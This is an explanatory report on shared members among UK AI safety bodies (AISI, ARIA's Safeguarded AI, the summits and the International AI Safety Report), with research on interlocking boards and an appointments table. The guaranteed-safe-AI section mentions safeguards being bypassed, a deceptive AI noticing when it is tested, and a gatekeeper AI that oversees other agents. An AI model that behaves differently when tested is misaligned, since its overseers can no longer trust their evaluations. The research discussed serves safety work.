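# Shared personnel and advisory roles across UK AI safety bodies and the Safeguarded AI programme

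## The UK bodies, the Safeguarded AI programme and the question about them

The United Kingdom has several separate public efforts to make advanced artificial intelligence safer. They include an institute inside government that tests AI models, an agency that funds research on mathematical guarantees of safety, a series of international summits and a scientific report on AI risks. Each has its own legal basis and line of accountability, but some people have served in more than one. The technology investor Matt Clifford chaired the agency while helping to prepare the first summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and also advised one of the agency's programmes. Whether these overlaps led the bodies to work together, or only let each benefit from the others' reputations, depends a good deal on what the bodies are and who can direct them.

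### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the part of the UK government that tests advanced AI systems and funds research on making them safe. It began in 2023 as a taskforce that the Prime Minister asked to build a research team that could evaluate risks from the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, since AI companies would otherwise be judging their own models. When the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, his department employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI.

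Hogarth's team, which liked to describe itself as a start-up inside government, was legally an ordinary part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its spending went through DSIT's accounts under the usual Treasury controls, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament for it. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State.

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on the Taskforce. In February 2025 the Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The speech came only days after an international AI summit in Paris, according to Sims in *UK's AI Safety Institute "recast" to become UK AI Security Institute*. Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that DSIT also gave the Institute a new team on criminal misuse.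 Under the narrower remit explained in a UK government ministerial letter, the Institute would study the most serious risks, especially those affecting national security, and leave bias and freedom of speech to other programmes.

AISI's place in government changed in July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. The Department for Business and Trade took on much of the science brief and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Responsibility for AISI passed instead to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from that month. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places AISI more exactly in a new unit that serves the Prime Minister directly, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The same unit houses a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance,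 a former chief scientific adviser. This taskforce directs the government's overall AI strategy and shares only its name with the 2023 taskforce. AISI's website still describes the Institute as a directorate of DSIT, which is out of date.

The testing continues under the new arrangement. In October 2026 the AI minister confirmed that the Institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with leading developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). AISI has remained part of a government department throughout these changes. The department funds it, and ministers can tell it what to work on.

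### ARIA and its independence from ministers

Ministers have much less say over the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research that will probably fail but would matter greatly if it worked. The government committed £800 million to it and modelled it on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). An agency of this kind hires programme leaders, gives each a large research goal and a budget, and allows them considerable freedom to choose which projects to fund.

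Taxpayers fund ARIA through grants from its sponsoring department. That department was DSIT until the break-up and is now BIST, as the science minister confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee (McDonald, 2026). ARIA's chief executive answers to Parliament for its spending, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits public bodies on Parliament's behalf, examines its accounts.

ARIA is legally a corporation separate from the Crown. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, the Secretary of State can give it orders only on national security grounds, for instance to end a partnership with a foreign laboratory. Ministers cannot order it to fund or abandon a project for other reasons. They can demand information from ARIA, but they cannot dissolve it before February 2032, ten years after the Act passed.

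The Act still lets the Secretary of State attach conditions to the grants, and the main restraint on ministers using those conditions to steer the research is a promise. In DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023), the department and the agency agreed that decisions on the programme portfolio "will be set by ARIA, not ministers", and that people with the relevant technical expertise would allocate money to projects. The agreement creates no legal powers or duties, but both sides undertake to work within it. It also exempts ARIA from much of the usual paperwork. For example, public bodies normally need approval for novel or contentious spending, but ARIA does not need it just because the research it funds is novel or contentious.

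The Secretary of State appoints ARIA's chair and nearly all the other non-executive members of its board, and may remove them on whatever grounds seem appropriate. Non-executives must form a majority of the board. The chair appoints the executive members after consulting the other non-executives, and a minister can block such an appointment only for reasons of national security. The government therefore has few ways to influence ARIA except by choosing board members, which is part of why their other posts are worth studying.

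Outsiders have fewer ways to see what ARIA does because the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request a public authority's records, does not cover it. The exemption was contentious from the start. In 2022 the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, decided that the government could not withhold the evidence behind the exemption, according to the barristers' bulletin *Looking Behind the Curtain* (5 Essex Chambers, 2022). A news site had brought the case, and experts said in openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) that the released discussions confirmed how weak the government's reasons were.

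The exemption has limits. Under the framework agreement, ARIA publishes the names of those it funds, except where national security forbids it. ARIA must also follow the Environmental Information Regulations, a separate set of disclosure rules. When someone used these to ask about its research on cooling the climate, ARIA released copies of the project proposals, and the Commissioner accepted in the ICO's *Advanced Research & Invention Agency* (2026) that it had held nothing more. Requests about AI will rarely count as requests for environmental information. Anyone who wants to see communications between ARIA and the government can still ask the sponsoring department, which may release whatever it holds, but ARIA need not send the department any papers to help it answer.

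### Safeguarded AI and guaranteed safe AI

Safeguarded AI is an ARIA programme with a budget of £59 million. Its founding idea belongs to a family of approaches that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined. David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, wrote the paper with sixteen others, including Bengio.

Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour can find faults but cannot show that none remain. They cite ChatGPT, which its developer evaluated for several months and whose safety precautions users got round within a day of its release. Tests also assume that the system will receive similar inputs in use and in the laboratory, and a deceptive system might notice whether it was being tested. They want a quantitative argument that the risk stays below a stated level, closer to what engineers must supply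 for aircraft or nuclear power plants.

The proposed approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, or another checkable guarantee, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes.

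A cold store for vaccines makes a small example. Suppose that an AI system switches the compressor on and off to save electricity.

- The specification: the temperature must always stay between 2 and 8 degrees.
- The world model: in any minute the temperature rises by at most 0.3 degrees when the compressor is off, and never falls; when it is on, the temperature drops by at least 0.1 and at most 0.5 degrees.
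- The system: the AI does as it likes between 4 and 6 degrees, but a fixed rule turns the compressor on above 6 and off below 4.

If the store starts between 4 and 6 degrees, its temperature can rise only from 6 or below, so it never gets above 6.3. It can fall only from 4 or above, so it never gets below 3.5. The same reasoning holds at every later minute, so the store always stays within the specification. This argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the AI or guess what it would choose.

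Compressors can break. If the model puts the probability of a breakdown in any hour at no more than one in a million, the guarantee becomes a bound on risk. The chance of a breakdown over the 8,760 hours of a year, and so of warm vaccines from that cause, is below 0.9 per cent. The paper accepts guarantees of this kind as well as outright proofs.

The method's weakness is that a proof covers only what the model includes. If somebody props the refrigerator door open and the temperature climbs two degrees a minute, the vaccines spoil even though the proof is still correct, because the model left out the door. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where it can. That is feasible for a refrigerator but far harder for an AI system that talks to millions of people. The specification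 is no easier, since it would need a mathematical definition of something like "harm". They admit that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. Much of the disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is over how well the method can work for systems more complex than a refrigerator.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The two fixed rules in the cold store work similarly on a small scale, letting the AI choose freely and overruling it only when a choice could break the specification. ARIA wanted to demonstrate the idea in settings where computers control physical equipment. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it hoped this would show a way to supply AI with far less risk than giving customers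 access to a general-purpose chatbot. The agency has since shifted towards software tools and cybersecurity.

### The summits and the International AI Safety Report

The UK held the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and in Paris in February 2025. The summit process is a series of diplomatic meetings, each with its own host government, rather than an institute or a funding agency.

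At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed that they needed a shared scientific account of the risks from the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. About 100 experts contributed, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). A panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advised Bengio, the chair.

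The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and which methods might reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, and the government stated that neither industry nor any government had influenced the content. But the UK commissioned the work, and AISI hosts the secretariat, which organises the reviewing and supports the writers. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent international home for it. AISI and the report therefore had a working connection from the beginning, regardless of who sat on their advisory boards.

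### Coordination and shared credibility

A *shared member* here is a person who has held roles in two or more of these bodies, at the same time or one after the other. Such a person might matter in two different ways.

*Coordination* happens when one body changes what it does because of another body's information, plans or money. For example, AISI and ARIA would have coordinated if AISI's tests exposed a type of failure and ARIA responded by moving funds to research on it. *Shared credibility* means that a body gains standing from a member's reputation or other posts without changing its work. A new institute would gain only credibility if foreign officials took it more seriously because a famous scientist advised it, but its staff worked as before. The same appointment can produce both.

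In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that Clifford would be vice-chair of its advisory board. He was already chair of ARIA and one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit, and the Taskforce said this "demonstrates the level of coordination across UK initiatives around frontier AI". Holding all three posts gave Clifford the opportunity to carry information between the bodies, but he may not have used it, or may have had to recuse himself when a subject concerned both. To establish coordination, one would need to find a decision that came out differently because of what he brought.

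Even matching decisions would not settle the question, because the bodies had other ways of learning about each other. Until July 2026 AISI and ARIA belonged to the same department, and the framework agreement required it to keep ARIA informed of relevant government policy. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser sits on ARIA's board by law. The reorganisation put the two bodies under different departments but left a ministerial link between them. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressed him as a member of both departments. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because bodies that already think alike tend to pick the same advisers. Dalrymple and Bengio were co-authors as well as colleagues in an ARIA programme.

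Any claim that the bodies share credibility needs its own evidence. A body that lists a distinguished adviser is trying to gain standing, and it succeeds only if someone whose opinion matters, such as a minister, a funder or an AI company, thinks better of it as a result. Some will think worse of it if they suspect that a small circle is giving posts to its friends.

Disclosure law makes the influence of shared members harder to investigate at ARIA than at AISI. AISI's emails and minutes are government records that the public can request under the Freedom of Information Act, with the usual exceptions, but ARIA's are not. If a shared member did change ARIA's position on something, the documents showing it might never become public, so a lack of published evidence from ARIA is weak grounds for concluding that nothing happened.

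## What research on shared board members says about coordination and reputation

Companies have shared directors since at least the early 1900s, and research on this practice gives some idea of what to expect from shared members in the UK bodies. Sociologists call it an *interlocking directorate*, or interlock, when someone who belongs to one organisation sits on the board of another. Most of the research is about companies, but the University of Oregon's *Director Interlocks* (2010), a set of teaching notes, also applies the term to foundations, charities and policy organisations.

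### Why organisations share directors

The sociologist Mark Mizruchi reviewed research on shared board members, known as interlocks, in "What Do Interlocks Do?" (1996). Scholars disagreed about who wanted these links and why. *Board Interlocking in Chilean Corporations* (Enrione and Zerboni, 2018) draws on his review and later work to set out the competing explanations.

The least charitable explanation for shared directors is that competitors use them to agree on prices. The United States banned competing firms from sharing directors in the Clayton Act of 1914, and the number of shared directors among leading firms then fell sharply. But nobody had systematic data on why firms had formed these links, so nobody could say how many had been for price-fixing.

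Another possibility is that one organisation depends on the other. A company that owes a bank a great deal of money may give a banker a seat on its board to win the bank over, which sociologists call co-optation. Or the bank may want the seat to monitor the borrower and exert some control over it. Mizruchi thought that researchers often could not tell these motives apart, because the banker ends up on the board either way. A list of appointments to public bodies also doesn't show why they were made.

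A company may also want legitimacy more than an alliance, since lenders and investors may trust it more if they recognise the names on its board. Enrione and Zerboni report that this explanation has received little attention, probably because it is hard to test and its predictions are very similar to those of the dependence theories.

The remaining explanations are about the directors themselves. A board seat brings pay, prestige and useful contacts, and Edward Zajac warned in 1988 that a person with two directorships may be acting on personal motives rather than linking the organisations. Members of a business elite may also invite one another on to boards because of their social ties. The supply of candidates can be small too. Researchers who studied large Dutch firms found that most appointments went to a limited group of experienced people, whom boards seemed to choose for their personal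 qualities rather than for the organisations they came from.

Collusion, co-optation and monitoring all involve some coordination, whereas legitimacy requires only shared credibility. If people hold several roles simply because there are few candidates, the overlap may involve neither coordination nor shared credibility. This is a serious possibility in the UK because the government had so little frontier AI expertise when Hogarth arrived.

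### Evidence that shared directors change decisions

In a 1991 study, Gerald Davis found that "poison pills" spread among American companies through shared directors. A poison pill is a defence that makes a hostile takeover very expensive, typically by letting existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply.

In *Interorganizational Imitation*, Pamela Haunschild (1993) found a similar pattern in a weightier decision, whether to buy another company. She studied acquisitions by 327 firms between 1981 and 1990. Managers who sat on another firm's board could watch it make acquisitions, and their own firms tended to imitate it. These managers were well placed to act on what they learned because they ran one of the two firms. Haunschild also tested rival explanations, and the evidence for imitation held up.

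Better evidence that shared directors *cause* coordination comes from Italy, which unexpectedly banned banks from sharing directors. *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* (Barone, Schivardi and Sette, 2025) studies firms that borrowed from several banks at once. It compares the interest rates the same firm paid to banks that had lost a shared director and to banks that had never had one, so differences between borrowers could not explain the result. The ban lowered rates at the first group of banks by 0.14 percentage points relative to the second, which saves the borrower €1,400 a year on a €1 million loan. The effect was stronger where the linked banks had a large joint share of the market, as one would expect if the shared directors had been helping them avoid competing.

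This kind of influence need not involve useful information. Barone, Mirenda and Mocetti (2020) also studied shared directors and bank lending, and concluded that the advantages of a connection came mainly from favouritism. A public funder might similarly back a project out of loyalty to a shared member, but this is unlikely to be what the Frontier AI Taskforce meant when it praised coordination.

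The effect of shared directors also depends on an organisation's other sources of information. If shared directors matter because they carry information, they should matter less to managers who can get it elsewhere. Haunschild and Beckman tested this in *When Do Interlocks Matter?* (1998) with three other sources of information about acquisitions. Two, including a chief executive's membership of the Business Roundtable, an association of American business leaders, weakened the effect of shared directors, but the third strengthened it. AISI and ARIA had other channels, so a shared member may have added less, but this is only a guess because the findings were mixed.

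It was once well established that shared directors helped practices spread among American companies, but Chu and Davis (2016), in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?*, found that they no longer explained this spread in data on more than 27,000 directors between 1997 and 2010. The network had thinned out. More than 90 people sat on five or more major boards in 1974, but by 2012 only one did. The loss of such people matters more than their number suggests, because someone on *n* boards connects *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of organisations. One person with five seats therefore connects ten pairs, twice as many as five people with two seats each.

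This thinning is a weak objection here because there are so few UK bodies. Clifford's three posts in September 2023 linked three pairs of them directly, without a long chain of boards in between. But a pattern that disappeared from American companies within a couple of decades is a poor basis for assumptions about a British research agency.

### Evidence that prominent members bring prestige

Young biotechnology companies are a good place to look for shared credibility, because outsiders find it hard to judge whether their science will work. In *Getting Off to a Good Start*, Higgins and Gulati (2003) traced five years of career history for more than 3,200 executives and directors of biotechnology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1979 and 1996. Companies whose leaders had worked for prominent pharmaceutical, healthcare or biotechnology firms were more likely to attract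 a prestigious investment bank to handle the sale, and such a bank's involvement reassures buyers.

The study measured how outsiders responded, which is the kind of evidence a claim of shared credibility needs. It does not show how much the banks were responding to famous names, because people from leading firms may also have run the companies better or joined the ones with the best prospects.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz came closer to separating reputation from influence in *Why do firms appoint CEOs as outside directors?* (2010). When a company appointed another firm's chief executive to its board for the first time, its share price reacted more favourably than when it appointed a different outsider. Yet these directors had no effect on the company's decisions, its own chief executive's pay or its operating performance, except that performance declined after one type of appointment. Investors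 were apparently rewarding the company for having attracted such a person. The chief executives also tended to join firms whose financial and investment policies already resembled those of their own firms, so the similarity could be mistaken for the directors' influence.

Chu and Davis describe how American boards became less keen to appoint well-connected directors after the Enron and WorldCom scandals in the early 2000s. Links to a disgraced company could damage a board's prestige, and many investors came to see holding many directorships as a sign that a director was too busy to do any of the jobs properly.

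### Experts who already agree

Two bodies can adopt the same policy because their advisers believe the same things. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) used the term *epistemic communities* for networks of experts whom governments consult about technical problems they do not understand. These experts explain what causes a problem, help governments identify their interests, and propose policies. *The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (2023), a study of space debris, lists what members share under Haas's definition: values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a political purpose.

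The theory explains how governments can end up with compatible policies, but compatible policies don't prove that the governments coordinated. Two research funders, for example, might both start paying for formal verification because each consulted someone who had read the same papers. If the funders shared a member, this would look like coordination even if that person had never mentioned one funder to the other.

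It is also hard to show that the experts caused the policy change. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists, and only one case at a time. A single case can show that experts recommended a policy and that a government adopted it, but the government may have adopted it for its own reasons.

According to Cross, these communities tend to succeed when the issue is uncertain and prominent and the policy process is at an early or technical stage. It also helps if the experts have access to decision-makers, good data, and more credibility and unity than their rivals. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applied these conditions to AI researchers and engineers. A shared member mainly improves access, so even a very well-connected one would only partly explain a policy.

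Recent work treats AI safety researchers and their supporters as a community of this kind. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces it to overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (trying to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and the long-term future. Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities that hold the community together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Its members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. As summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues observed that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, that its members risk all thinking alike, and that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy.

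People disagree about how much this community has achieved. Participants in a workshop described in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credited it with the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring summits. Kalish, in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, found that it had many features of an epistemic community but no lasting influence on policy in either country. Rivalry between the two countries and the turn towards deregulation in the United States hindered it. If Kalish is right, shared beliefs among experts are not enough to produce a policy, and the British government's willingness to listen also needs explaining.

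It is also hard to decide who belongs to the AI safety community. *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argues that shared concerns hold the community together and that nobody can define it precisely. This makes it easy to count anyone who supported a policy as a member after the event, in which case the theory explains very little.

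### Four tests for the UK bodies

To establish that a shared member produced coordination, one would want answers to four questions.

1. Did the person's roles overlap in time?
2. Did the person have power, or a channel for passing on information, in both bodies?
3. Did one body change course in a way that someone can trace to the other?
4. Would the change have been unlikely without the shared person?

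Dates of appointment usually show whether roles overlapped. If they did, the person had the opportunity to carry current information in both directions, but the dates don't show whether they did so. Someone who left one body before joining the other could still bring knowledge and contacts to the second, but had less opportunity to influence the first. Overlap matters less for reputation, since the biotechnology executives brought prestige from jobs they had already left.

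A person's power to influence decisions, and their channels for doing so, depend on their role. The managers Haunschild studied could act on what they saw because they ran a company, whereas an adviser has to persuade somebody else. Bengio advised Safeguarded AI but did not run it. Regular meetings with the people who make decisions may give someone enough of a channel, unless recusal keeps them out of the relevant meetings. The outside chief executives studied by Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz sat on boards with real authority and still changed very little, so showing that someone could have influenced a decision is weak evidence that they did.

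Tracing a change of course requires evidence of what a body intended beforehand, what it did afterwards and what it heard from the other body in between. Haunschild could look for a pattern across hundreds of firms, but there are only a handful of UK bodies, so the evidence has to come from documents or from people who were present. Good evidence would show that the bodies coordinated, though they may have done so through officials unconnected to the shared member. A lack of records from ARIA is weaker evidence against coordination than a lack of records from AISI, because ARIA is exempt from freedom of information requests.

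The last question is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the shared member. The Italian ban removed shared directors from many banks at once and left others for comparison, but the UK has had no such experiment. Researchers can still ask whether the plan existed before the appointment, whether officials already had the same information, and whether similar bodies abroad did the same thing without a shared member. If joint work stops when the person leaves, that suggests it depended on them, although a change of budget or minister could have the same effect. If it continues, they were no longer necessary by then, but they may have been the reason it began.

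## Who held which roles, and when

Clifford and Bengio account for nearly all the overlap between the UK bodies. DSIT recorded start and end dates for most of Clifford's government posts. Bengio's advisory roles are harder to date because organisations announce when eminent advisers join but rarely when they leave. Records can therefore show that someone joined two bodies more easily than that they served both at the same time.

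### Matt Clifford

Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, became ARIA's first chair in July 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns over role* (2026). The agency did not formally exist until early 2023. Its founding chief executive, Ilan Gur, was the government's second choice after the first withdrew for personal reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency gets CEO and chairman* (2022).

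In September 2025 the government re-appointed Clifford for a term ending on 14 August 2030, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). After taking a job at the AI company Anthropic, he decided on 6 September 2026 to resign, and the science minister, McDonald, agreed that he would stay until 6 November. At the start of December, ARIA's *Our team* page listed no chair.

His government posts began and ended during those four years. DSIT published the dates in *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, a register it last updated in February 2025. He was the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit from 1 August 2023 until 2 November, the summit's last day. The transcript of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) shows that MPs were still introducing him by that title on 8 November.

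Clifford joined the advisory board while he still held the summit job. The Frontier AI Taskforce named him vice-chair of the board on 7 September 2023, and the technology news site UKTN (2023) dated his recruitment to August. When the Taskforce became AISI, the government kept the board to advise the new body (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, 2023). DSIT's register gives 3 November, the day after he left the summit job, as the start of his service on AISI's board, but that date reflects the board's change of name, and he had already sat on it for at least eight weeks.

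His departure from AISI's board is harder to date. DSIT listed the role as ongoing in February 2025, and called him the Institute's vice-chair elsewhere in the same register. AISI's *About* page now gives that title to Jade Leung, formerly its chief technology officer, and does not mention Clifford. The page refers to the AI Taskforce that the government set up in July 2026, so it must date from that month or later. He had therefore stopped being vice-chair by the second half of 2026, but nobody seems to have announced when.

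Clifford also held two posts on the economic uses of AI. He was lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's strategy for spreading AI through the economy, from 22 July to 3 September 2024, and became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025. DSIT published the planned end date of that appointment, 12 January 2026, eleven months in advance. He may have finished early, since Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

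### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He teaches at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the same city. He joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023 as one of its first members, so he and Clifford served together from the start. Their colleagues included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher.

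On 2 November 2023, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report, in a statement by the summit's chair, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). In Mila's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* (2023), Bengio described this as an appointment by the UK government. By then he was already advising the organisation that would provide his secretariat. Mila later took on part of the secretariat's work. The report's second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila.

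He was certainly on AISI's board up to May 2024, when its *Fourth progress report* still listed him as a member, and probably up to mid-2026. In June 2026, AISI's website still described an advisory board that included him, though the current version does not mention one. The website is weak evidence because it can be out of date.

ARIA made Bengio scientific director of Safeguarded AI on 7 August 2024. In *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), ARIA said he would advise the whole programme but concentrate on developing specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools, and on trying out the gatekeeper in safety-critical settings.

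It is not known whether he still holds the post, but there are reasons to doubt it. In 2026, ARIA's website did not list him in the programme team. It did list Dalrymple, who by then was only a technical adviser, so ARIA does not leave out advisers as a rule. ARIA has also redirected both of the parts he was going to concentrate on. The 2026 safety report lists his affiliations as the university, Mila and LawZero, a non-profit that he founded and that AISI now funds. The report does not mention ARIA, but this is weak evidence that he has left, because it also omits his post on AISI's board.

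Bengio gained another connection with AISI in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project, its fund for alignment research. The Tech.eu article *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) listed ARIA among the partners. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also supports Bengio's research, named him as one of four people on the fund's advisory board. By June 2026 the Alignment Project listed seven expert advisers, including Bengio and one still to be confirmed. Even if he had left AISI's main board by then, he was still advising its fund.

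Bengio's most recent post is outside the UK. According to Mila, he and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chaired the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, published on 1 July 2026. The post may have affected one UK body, though it does not connect two. In his foreword to the second safety report, Bengio wrote that the report's narrower scope would help it complement the UN panel. This is small-scale coordination, but it did not depend on him, because the UN had created the panel by a public resolution in 2025 and anyone planning the report would have known about it.

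### Safeguarded AI's directors and other links to the report

Dalrymple ran Safeguarded AI for almost three years, which puts his start around mid-2023. He then handed over to Nora Ammann, as ARIA reported in *Term-limited by design* on 30 April 2026. The timing was not unusual, since ARIA usually appoints programme directors for three years, with a possible two-year extension.

Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch. In *New executive team and board* she said that Dalrymple had encouraged her to apply, and that she was leaving PIBBSS, a research organisation she had co-founded and led since 2021. She was still the programme's technical specialist on 28 November 2025, when ARIA (2025) published an interview with Dalrymple, so the handover took place in the five months after that. Around the same time, on 2 February 2026, Kathleen Fisher, a specialist in cybersecurity and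 formal methods, succeeded Gur as the agency's chief executive.

It is not clear who directs the programme now. ARIA listed Ammann as programme director on its website in mid-2026. By late November her name was no longer on the team list, although an older update on the same page still announced her appointment.

Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann appears to have held a post with AISI, the summit or the report, so neither is a shared member. Their connection with Bengio outside ARIA is intellectual, as all three helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a senior adviser to the 2026 safety report, also helped write it. His involvement could help explain any ideas the report and the programme share, but co-writing a paper does not count as holding a shared post.

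Nicole Wheeler is a clearer case of a shared member. Bengio and colleagues list her under ARIA in the report's 24-person writing group. She gave ARIA a direct connection to the report that did not depend on Bengio, though one writer among so many may have had little effect on it.

### Government scientists and AISI's leaders

Patrick Vallance, now Lord Vallance, was the first to hold the seat on ARIA's board that the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* reserves for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Angela McLean took it over when she succeeded him in April 2023. The government then brought Vallance back as an ordinary non-executive, which it announced that June in *Sir Patrick Vallance stays on at the UK’s Agency for world-changing ideas* (2023). He had left by the financial year that began in April 2025. He now leads the AI Taskforce, which has Leung as its security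 adviser, so he works close to AISI in government, although he did not hold the ARIA and Taskforce posts at the same time.

McLean is easy to confuse with Chris Johnson, who was chief scientific adviser to DSIT alone. Johnson was the UK's nominee to the advisory panel of the *International AI Safety Report* in July 2025, according to the UK government's panel list. He was not on ARIA's board, though he had DSIT colleagues close to both ARIA and AISI.

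No leader of AISI seems to have held a post at ARIA, though AISI gave ARIA's chair a seat on its advisory board. Ian Hogarth has chaired the Institute and its predecessor since 12 June 2023, and he declared no role at ARIA in DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind as a research director (Hogarth 2024, *Third progress report*), and Leung joined in October 2023. None of the three was on ARIA's board in June 2023, in the 2025–26 financial year or in December 2026, and ARIA's lists of advisers for the two later dates do not include them. They could still have had less visible roles, such as reviewing a funding proposal.

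Hogarth and Clifford had business interests in common. Hogarth is a partner at the investment firm Plural, and DSIT lists a Plural fund among Clifford's investments. Hogarth also chairs Phasecraft, a quantum computing company in which Clifford declared a shareholding. The two chairs therefore probably had other reasons to be in touch, in which case Clifford's place on the advisory board would have added less to their contact. These ties don't show that they discussed ARIA or AISI.

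AISI's civil servants also moved between government posts. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's office. In late 2025 he became interim head of AI policy at DSIT, the department that sponsored ARIA, and Adam Beaumont, formerly of GCHQ, temporarily replaced him. The current director is Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Such officials can carry plans between parts of government without appearing on a list of board members.

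### The appointments in one table

| Person | Body | Role | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | ARIA | Chair | July 2022 | 6 November 2026 | Chemistry World; McDonald |
| Matt Clifford | 2023 summit | Prime Minister's representative | 1 August 2023 | 2 November 2023 | DSIT |
| Matt Clifford | AISI (at first the Frontier AI Taskforce) | Vice-chair of advisory board | By 7 September 2023 | Unknown; in post February 2025 | Frontier AI Taskforce; DSIT |
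| Matt Clifford | UK government | Lead reviewer, AI Opportunities Action Plan | 22 July 2024 | 3 September 2024 | DSIT |
| Matt Clifford | UK government | Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser | 13 January 2025 | 12 January 2026 (planned) | DSIT |
| Yoshua Bengio | AISI (at first the Frontier AI Taskforce) | Advisory board member | By 7 September 2023 | Unknown; in post May 2024, probably June 2026 | Frontier AI Taskforce; AISI |
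| Yoshua Bengio | International AI Safety Report | Chair | 2 November 2023 | Unknown; in post February 2026 | UK government; Bengio and colleagues |
| Yoshua Bengio | Safeguarded AI | Scientific director | 7 August 2024 | Unknown | ARIA |
| Yoshua Bengio | Alignment Project | Expert adviser | July 2025 | Unknown; listed June 2026 | Schmidt Sciences; The Alignment Project |
| Yoshua Bengio | UN scientific panel | Co-chair of first report | By July 2026 | Unknown | Mila |
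| David Dalrymple | Safeguarded AI | Programme director, then technical adviser | About mid-2023 | Handed over by 30 April 2026 | ARIA |
| Nora Ammann | Safeguarded AI | Technical specialist, then programme director | Director by 30 April 2026 | Unknown | ARIA |
| Nicole Wheeler (ARIA) | International AI Safety Report | Writing group | 2026 edition | 2026 edition | Bengio and colleagues |
| Stuart Russell | International AI Safety Report | Senior adviser | 2026 edition | 2026 edition | Bengio and colleagues |
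| Patrick Vallance | ARIA | Board member | Early 2023 | Before April 2025 | UK government; ARIA |
| Angela McLean | ARIA | Board member as Government Chief Scientific Adviser | April 2023 | In post December 2026 | ARIA |
| Chris Johnson | International AI Safety Report | UK nominee to advisory panel | By July 2025 | Unknown | UK government |
| Ian Hogarth | AISI (at first the Frontier AI Taskforce) | Chair | 12 June 2023 | Still listed in late 2026 | DSIT; AISI |

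### How many links were there at any one time?

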